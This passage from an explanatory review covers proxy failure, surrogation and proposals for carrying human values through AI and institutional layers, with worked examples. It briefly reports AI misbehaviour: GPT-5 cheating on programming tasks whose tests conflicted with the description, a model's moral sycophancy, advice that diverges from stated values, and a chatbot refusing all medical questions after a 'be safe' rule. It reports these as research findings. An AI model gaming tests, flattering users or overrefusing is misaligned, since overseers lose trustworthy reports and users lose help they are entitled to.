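The brain uses bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, as a proxy for how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs raise this signal without providing the value, and companies can profit by designing food or videos that do the same. The choices a company records may then be poor evidence of what its customers want, so the first loss can occur before anyone measures anything.

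In his commentary *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on the wider perspective from which one judges it. On this view, an addiction is a success for the dopamine system but a failure for the whole person. John and colleagues reply that the larger system's perspective should not always take priority. A market encompasses its customers, but raising profit doesn't justify making them addicted. Their reply is the better guide when a chain of proxies starts from what the people it serves care about.

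Appropriation makes detection less likely, because a firm that gains when a value is lost sees good results. The same can happen when several parties gain. Watve's commentary describes how academic journals and their authors both benefit from a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Funders may benefit too, since the research they paid for looks more important. Everyone who could easily check whether the impact factor still reflects good science therefore has a reason not to.

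### Why people stop looking

People can lose sight of a value even when they would gain nothing from ignoring it. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term surrogation for acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. They explain it by attribute substitution, a mental shortcut in which someone answers an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a manager asked whether guests are satisfied might instead answer what last month's score was.

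In two experiments, managers were more likely to mistake a measure of a company's strategy for the strategy itself (surrogation) when their pay depended on one measure than when it depended on several. Using several measures may help because they sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the strategy.

Surrogation means mistaking a measure for the thing it measures, which is different from chasing a bonus. A hotel manager whose bonus depends on a checkout survey can spend her budget on free chocolates at the desk, which raise the score, or on quieter air conditioning, which helps guests sleep. When the bonus ends, she will stop buying chocolates if she only wanted the bonus, but will carry on if she has come to believe that the score is satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people continued to favour the measure after the incentive had gone, even when doing so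 put them at a disadvantage.

Paul Black and colleagues found in 2021 that just giving managers a measure can lead to surrogation, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. A company that displays daily active users on an office screen may therefore influence what its engineers think they are working for, even without setting them a target.

Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 senior and middle managers and found that some executives deliberately designed dashboards, which are displays of key measures, so that managers below them would concentrate on the numbers. This can be sensible if the measures are good, because not everyone has time to regularly reconsider the company's strategy. But if the measures are poor, it removes a safeguard, because the people closest to the work no longer compare each number with its purpose.

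Wells Fargo, an American bank, had a strategy of building long-term relationships with customers. It measured this by cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued in 2019 that managers had come to treat the measure as the strategy. John and colleagues describe how the incentives led staff to open accounts for customers without their knowledge. By that measure, a customer with several accounts she never asked for would appear to have a close relationship with the bank.

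Surrogation can be reduced. Choi, Hecht and Tayler later found that managers were less prone to it if they had helped to choose the strategy, though merely discussing the strategy did not have the same effect. Jeremiah Bentley found that letting people explain their decisions in writing also reduced it. John and colleagues worry about a slower process, in which close supervision by metrics leaves doctors and teachers with less time and motivation for the parts of their jobs that are hard to measure, which are also the parts most likely to contain an omitted feature.

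### Detecting a loss, locating it and acting on it

A survey that finds widespread regret shows that value has been lost, but not where. To find where, an analyst needs to compare the survey with every proxy in the chain for the same users. In the earlier example, the survey disagrees with the first proxy for 26% of users, the second for 31% and the third for 35%. If every link were perfect, each figure would be 20%, so each link must be losing something. If all three figures had been 35%, the first link would have caused all the loss, and improving the later ones would achieve nothing. Few people inside an organisation can make this comparison, because each team usually keeps only its own numbers.

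Another method is to change a single link and hold the rest constant. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they retrained their models on illness instead of medical cost, using the same patients and method.

John and colleagues distinguish open proxy failure, in which the proxy was always poor, from closed proxy failure, in which it became worse once people pursued it. Comparing the proxy with a side channel before and after it becomes a target can show which occurred. This matters because relying more heavily on a proxy can still help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

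A correct diagnosis helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. Facebook's staff had a tested way to slow the spread of false content but could not extend it without Mark Zuckerberg's approval. GPT-5 cheated far less once researchers gave it an approved way to stop, although it had access to the conflicting description and tests from the start.

A layer that can stop work will sometimes do so because of a false alarm. If 5% of 10,000 programming tasks contained a conflict and SpecGuard performed as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would raise 285 correct alarms and 570 false ones. Direct judgement would raise about 300 correct alarms and 220 false ones, but it would also approve about 200 faulty tasks, compared with about 40 for SpecGuard. Two out of three SpecGuard alarms would be false, so a team would need someone to check each one before stopping work. The formal proofs make checking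 easier, because a reviewer can see which test conflicts with the intended behaviour and decide whether SpecGuard has interpreted the description correctly. When Biyani and Dvijotham reviewed 60 of the proofs by hand, they judged 52 to be faithful to the original task.

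## Proposals for carrying a value through the layers intact

Side channels and alarms help only after a layer has lost something. Edelman and colleagues propose "full-stack alignment" to prevent the loss, by simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. Fixing the model alone is not enough, because a model that perfectly follows its company's intentions can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with those of its users. Each layer would need a description of the value that the next layer can use without turning it into a count.

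### What preferences and plain text leave out

Economists and AI developers usually represent what people want as preferences, which are rankings of options, often inferred from choices. Edelman and colleagues object that a choice can come from a value, an impulse, an addiction or social pressure, and a ranking doesn't show which. For example, career ranks above relationships both for someone who is ambitious and for someone whose family pressures them to succeed.

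Economists have tried to correct preferences, for example by excluding choices people make while addicted. But someone then has to decide what counts as addiction, and a preference ranking does not determine that. Consistent preferences are not enough either. Neth points out that an AI system could obey every axiom of decision theory and still kill everyone, because the axioms do not restrict its goals.

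A ranking also leaves out reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can record that she values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination as a way to avoid flu. An AI system that learned from her behaviour might conclude that she values vaccination for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues showed how badly an agent can behave when it confuses means and ends in this way.

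The other common method is to write values down in ordinary language, as developers do in the principles they give to chatbots. These principles can include reasons, but they don't have to, and they need not specify how they relate to one another. Edelman and colleagues imagine a chatbot instructed to "be helpful" and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing would help the student learn, and the principle does not settle which matters more. If the developer later adds "but be safe", the model might start refusing all medical questions. Values written in plain text can also be slogans, such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side or a considered view about child welfare. A reader can't tell which from the words alone.

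### What a thick model has to represent

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value". The term covers any structured representation that separates values from fads and addictions, includes shared norms as well as individual wants, and records enough of a value's justification that people or machines can apply it in new situations. They compare such a model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they talk about.

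They describe four ways to add this structure:

- Restrict what a value can be about, for example by admitting only what people consider part of living well and excluding mere means, such as wealth.
- Require a connection to real life, so that a norm counts only if a community actually accepts or practises it.
- Test whether something stays beneficial from many points of view, as honesty tends to.
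- Ask whether a new value improves on an old one. Respect for the listener, for instance, might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

The most developed proposal is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants wanted it to answer "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would pay attention to, for example, whether she could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, and an algorithm searches it for the values that participants consider wisest.

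The first trial, in 2023, involved 500 Americans, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind the method. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is high for such a divisive subject, but it measures only what people thought of the procedure. The procedure does not include training a model on the result, so the figure is not evidence that anyone would get better answers.

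### One request about health

Suppose Elena, who is 63, tells a health assistant that she wants to live well. When it asks what she means, she says she hopes to walk in the hills with her grandchildren next summer. A product team at the company that makes the assistant sets targets, and an insurer pays for the service. The company could encode her request in at least three ways.

| Encoding | What the assistant works from | What the product team receives | What the insurer receives |
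|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | 8,000 steps a day | Average daily steps | Share of users who meet their step target |
| Written principle | "Support the user's health and wellbeing" | The principle, and a score the team chooses for it | The principle and the score |
| Structured value | Hill walks, for time with her grandchildren; daily steps only if they build stamina | Users' aims, their reasons, and whether each activity still serves them | Share of users closer to their own aims, with a sample of the reasons |

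In March, Elena hurts her knee. De Font-Reaulx offers a formula that shows what should change. The value of an activity is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If only one other outcome matters, the formula is

value of activity = worth in itself + (chance of outcome with activity − chance without) × value of outcome

Suppose the hill walk is worth 100 points more to Elena than missing it, and exercise is worth nothing to her in itself.

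| | Chance of the hill walk without it | Chance with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 steps, before the injury | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| 8,000 steps, after the injury | 30% | 15% | −15 |
| Swimming, after the injury | 30% | 50% | +20 |

An assistant that has only the step target keeps urging her to walk. One with the written principle may well suggest rest, since a good language model can take her knee into account, but the product team could still treat opening the app every day as a sign of wellbeing. The structured value includes the reason for the steps, so the assistant can suggest swimming instead and the team can count the swimming as a success.

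Reasons also help a system infer wishes a person has never expressed. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health, which nearly everyone values. Elena's assistant could likewise infer that she would want to know if a new medicine might make her dizzy on a steep path.

But a company with a million users cannot read a million sets of reasons. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* proposes showing companies "hybrid metrics" that combine engagement with satisfaction and wellbeing, and showing oversight bodies reported harms and "value preservation metrics". These are still proxies, and a hybrid metric can rise while satisfaction falls. If engagement makes up 70% of the metric and satisfaction 30%, a redesign that raises engagement by 10% and lowers satisfaction by 15% raises the metric by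 2.5%. With the structured version, though, someone who doubts the number can go back to the reasons behind it.

### Five applications and one contract

Edelman and colleagues apply thick models to two kinds of institution and three kinds of AI agent.

| Area | Failure they want to prevent | Proposed use of structured values |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | An engaging assistant makes vulnerable people dependent on it | Clarify what users want from it and keep means separate from ends |
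| Agents that follow social norms | A moderator bans minority users for reclaiming a slur | Learn norms from how communities behave, and ask which rules people could justify to one another |
| Negotiation between agents | A minor trade dispute escalates to sanctions and cyberattacks | Let agents make commitments based on values |
| The economy | Companies profit from products that do people no good | Pay suppliers for the benefit they provide |
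| Democratic regulation | A company gets permits for a project before the people it displaces can respond | Let AI representatives apply voters' recorded values to new cases |

The economic proposal does most to address revenue, the last proxy in the social media chain. An AI "market intermediary" would find out what thousands of customers hope to gain, negotiate with suppliers on their behalf, and pay each supplier according to its measured contribution.

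A hypothetical gym has 1,000 members who each pay $480 a year. Of these, 300 achieve what they joined for, and a coaching programme that costs $60,000 would help another 250. At these fees, the gym recovers that cost only if coaching brings in or keeps 125 members, and members who pay but never come are the cheapest to serve. If an intermediary instead paid the gym $200 per member and $600 for each one who achieved their aim, coaching would bring in $150,000, a profit of $90,000, even with no new members.

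The gym could cheat under the new payment by recruiting people who would have succeeded anyway or by steering members towards easy aims. The intermediary has to estimate how many members would have succeeded without the gym, so that it pays only for the gym's contribution. CMS faces a similar problem when it calculates expected readmissions, but unlike the intermediary, it has a clear event to count. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure such benefits without inviting manipulation, and who should bear the risk when results take years.

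In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute sought testers for a social app it would use to study market intermediaries. Its list of publications up to early 2026 includes no results from that research.

### Who decides what counts as a value

A grammar for values is less neutral than the comparison suggests, because it rejects some of what people say they care about. Moral Graph Elicitation filters out statements that are merely means or expressions of ideology. But someone who grew up poor may see wealth as part of a secure life, and a believer may object that scripture was the value and the talk of mentors was a polite substitute. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Elena, the company and her insurer could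 each answer differently, even if they had the same record of her reasons.

Reasons can also rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI system should do for someone who smokes only because he wrongly believes it is almost harmless. The system could respect his present wish by helping him smoke, or respect what he would want if he knew more by discouraging him. A structured record could reveal the false belief, but it would not determine which wish the system should follow.

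Asking people about their values can also change those values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A chatbot that interviews millions of people could therefore shift their answers to suit its owner. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern this influence, since they cannot avoid having it.

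Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that developers cannot reach a fully aligned end state, because general-purpose models have too many possible uses and outputs for anyone to list. Edelman and colleagues hope that recorded reasons will carry over to cases nobody listed, but they have not yet shown this in a deployed system.

### Revenue targets, gaming and scale

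A richer description of a value does not give anyone a motive to act on it. Instagram's managers kept the break reminder off by default to protect core metrics. A record of each teenager's reasons for wanting to sleep would probably not have changed that decision, but it could have made the decision harder to defend before a regulator or court with access to the record.

Structured values also depend on a model recognising them correctly. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) tests this with 1,000 short Russian texts and a standard set of ten values, because mistaken labels can affect profiling and recommendations. If a system recorded Elena's wish as "achievement" when she meant closeness to her family, every later layer would receive the wrong value in a well-structured form.

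Models can also learn to look principled. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (2026) suggests checking whether a model applies its values consistently, both in new situations and under pressure. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows why the first check is not enough. In its experiment, a language model was trained on rewards it gave to its own moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its rate of moral sycophancy, or siding with whoever was telling the story, barely changed (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

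Very few people are working on these proposals. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five full-time researchers work on the wider approach. No company has yet shown that a structured value can pass from its users through a product team to its investors and still influence a decision that costs money.

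### Sending the purpose along with the metric

A simpler remedy is to tell each layer what its target is for. This addresses surrogation and needs no special format. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles it had used to train its Claude models with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The company argued that models need to understand why developers want certain behaviour to exercise good judgement in new situations. Anthropic researchers have also proposed training a model on documents about its specification before showing it examples of good behaviour, since examples alone can leave the intended lesson unclear.

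The Meaning Alignment Institute called the new constitution a big step forward. The old wording was loose enough for a company under commercial pressure to count flattery as "helpful". The new document divides honesty into seven components, such as being calibrated and non-manipulative. But the institute complained that the document "still lacks a type system", meaning formal rules for what counts as a value and how values relate. Without those rules, it is hard to trace a mistake back to the value that produced it.

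Explaining a purpose also does not guarantee that the receiver will follow it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has models state which values they would encourage in a situation, then compares these with the advice they give, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. It reports that the advice can still differ from the stated values after reasoning. Among people, the main drawback is the time it takes everyone who receives the purpose to interpret it. Some of them also earn more by ignoring it.

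### Updating the proxy and limiting the pressure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies for the damage that an incomplete proxy does to the features it omits. The earlier three-feature example can illustrate them. In that example, people value x + y + z and start with 2 of each. The best achievable value is 9, but a system that maximises x alone ends at 4.46.

The first remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything its proxy leaves out. The system then has to stop when the spare resources run out, at a value of 8. The second remedy is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Combining the two works best. In each round, the proxy covers two features, the one that would add the most to people's value per unit of resources and the one that would add the least, and everything else stays fixed.

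| Round | Features in the proxy | x | y | z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, after the first remedy | | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | x and y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 8.64 |
| 2 | x and z | 2.81 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 8.94 |
| 3 | x and y | 3.09 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 8.98 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best achievable value, although no single proxy covers all three features. The proof depends on strong assumptions. Neth objects that people must measure every feature and know how much each one matters at every stage, in which case they hardly need a proxy. The system must also leave alone features that nobody may be monitoring. If people update the proxy without freezing the other features, the system must not change the world faster than they can react. Real institutions often react slowly. For example, Facebook took more than two years to set the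 weight on angry reactions to zero.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, pursue it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult because harm may appear late or have another cause. If a hospital's death rate rises after it adopts a target, the target may be a mistake, or the hospital may be admitting sicker patients. Another option is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them, but they can all miss the same feature.

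Removing a layer can also help, since it removes the errors that layer adds. But the remaining layers then have more to do, and any feature of the value missing from the first proxy stays missing. For example, dropping the separate reward model does not remove the labellers' biases.

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thick models of value | Missing reasons, and means mistaken for ends | Long interviews, and a dispute over what counts as a value |
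| Purpose sent with the metric | Surrogation | Receivers must interpret it and may have no motive to follow it |
| Shorter chain | Errors added at each link | More work for the remaining layers |
| Other features held constant | Damage to omitted features | Monitoring them, and giving up useful trade-offs |
| Regular updates to the proxy | Omitted features, and proxies that stop working | Repeated measurement of everything that matters |
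| Several proxies at once | Errors specific to one proxy | More to measure, with shared gaps remaining |
| Stopping early | Over-optimisation | Some lost gains, and the need for a reliable sign of harm |

Neth also offers a way to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. The "ideal proxy loss" is the best achievable value minus the value obtained by maximising the proxy. In the three-feature example, it is 4.54 for x alone and 1.95 for x + y, so adding y to the proxy is worth up to 2.59. If adding z then used up 3 units of value, maximising the complete value would leave 6, less than the 7.05 from maximising x + y. Pursuing x alone and stopping once the spare resources ran out would give 8, more than either, if someone could tell when to stop.
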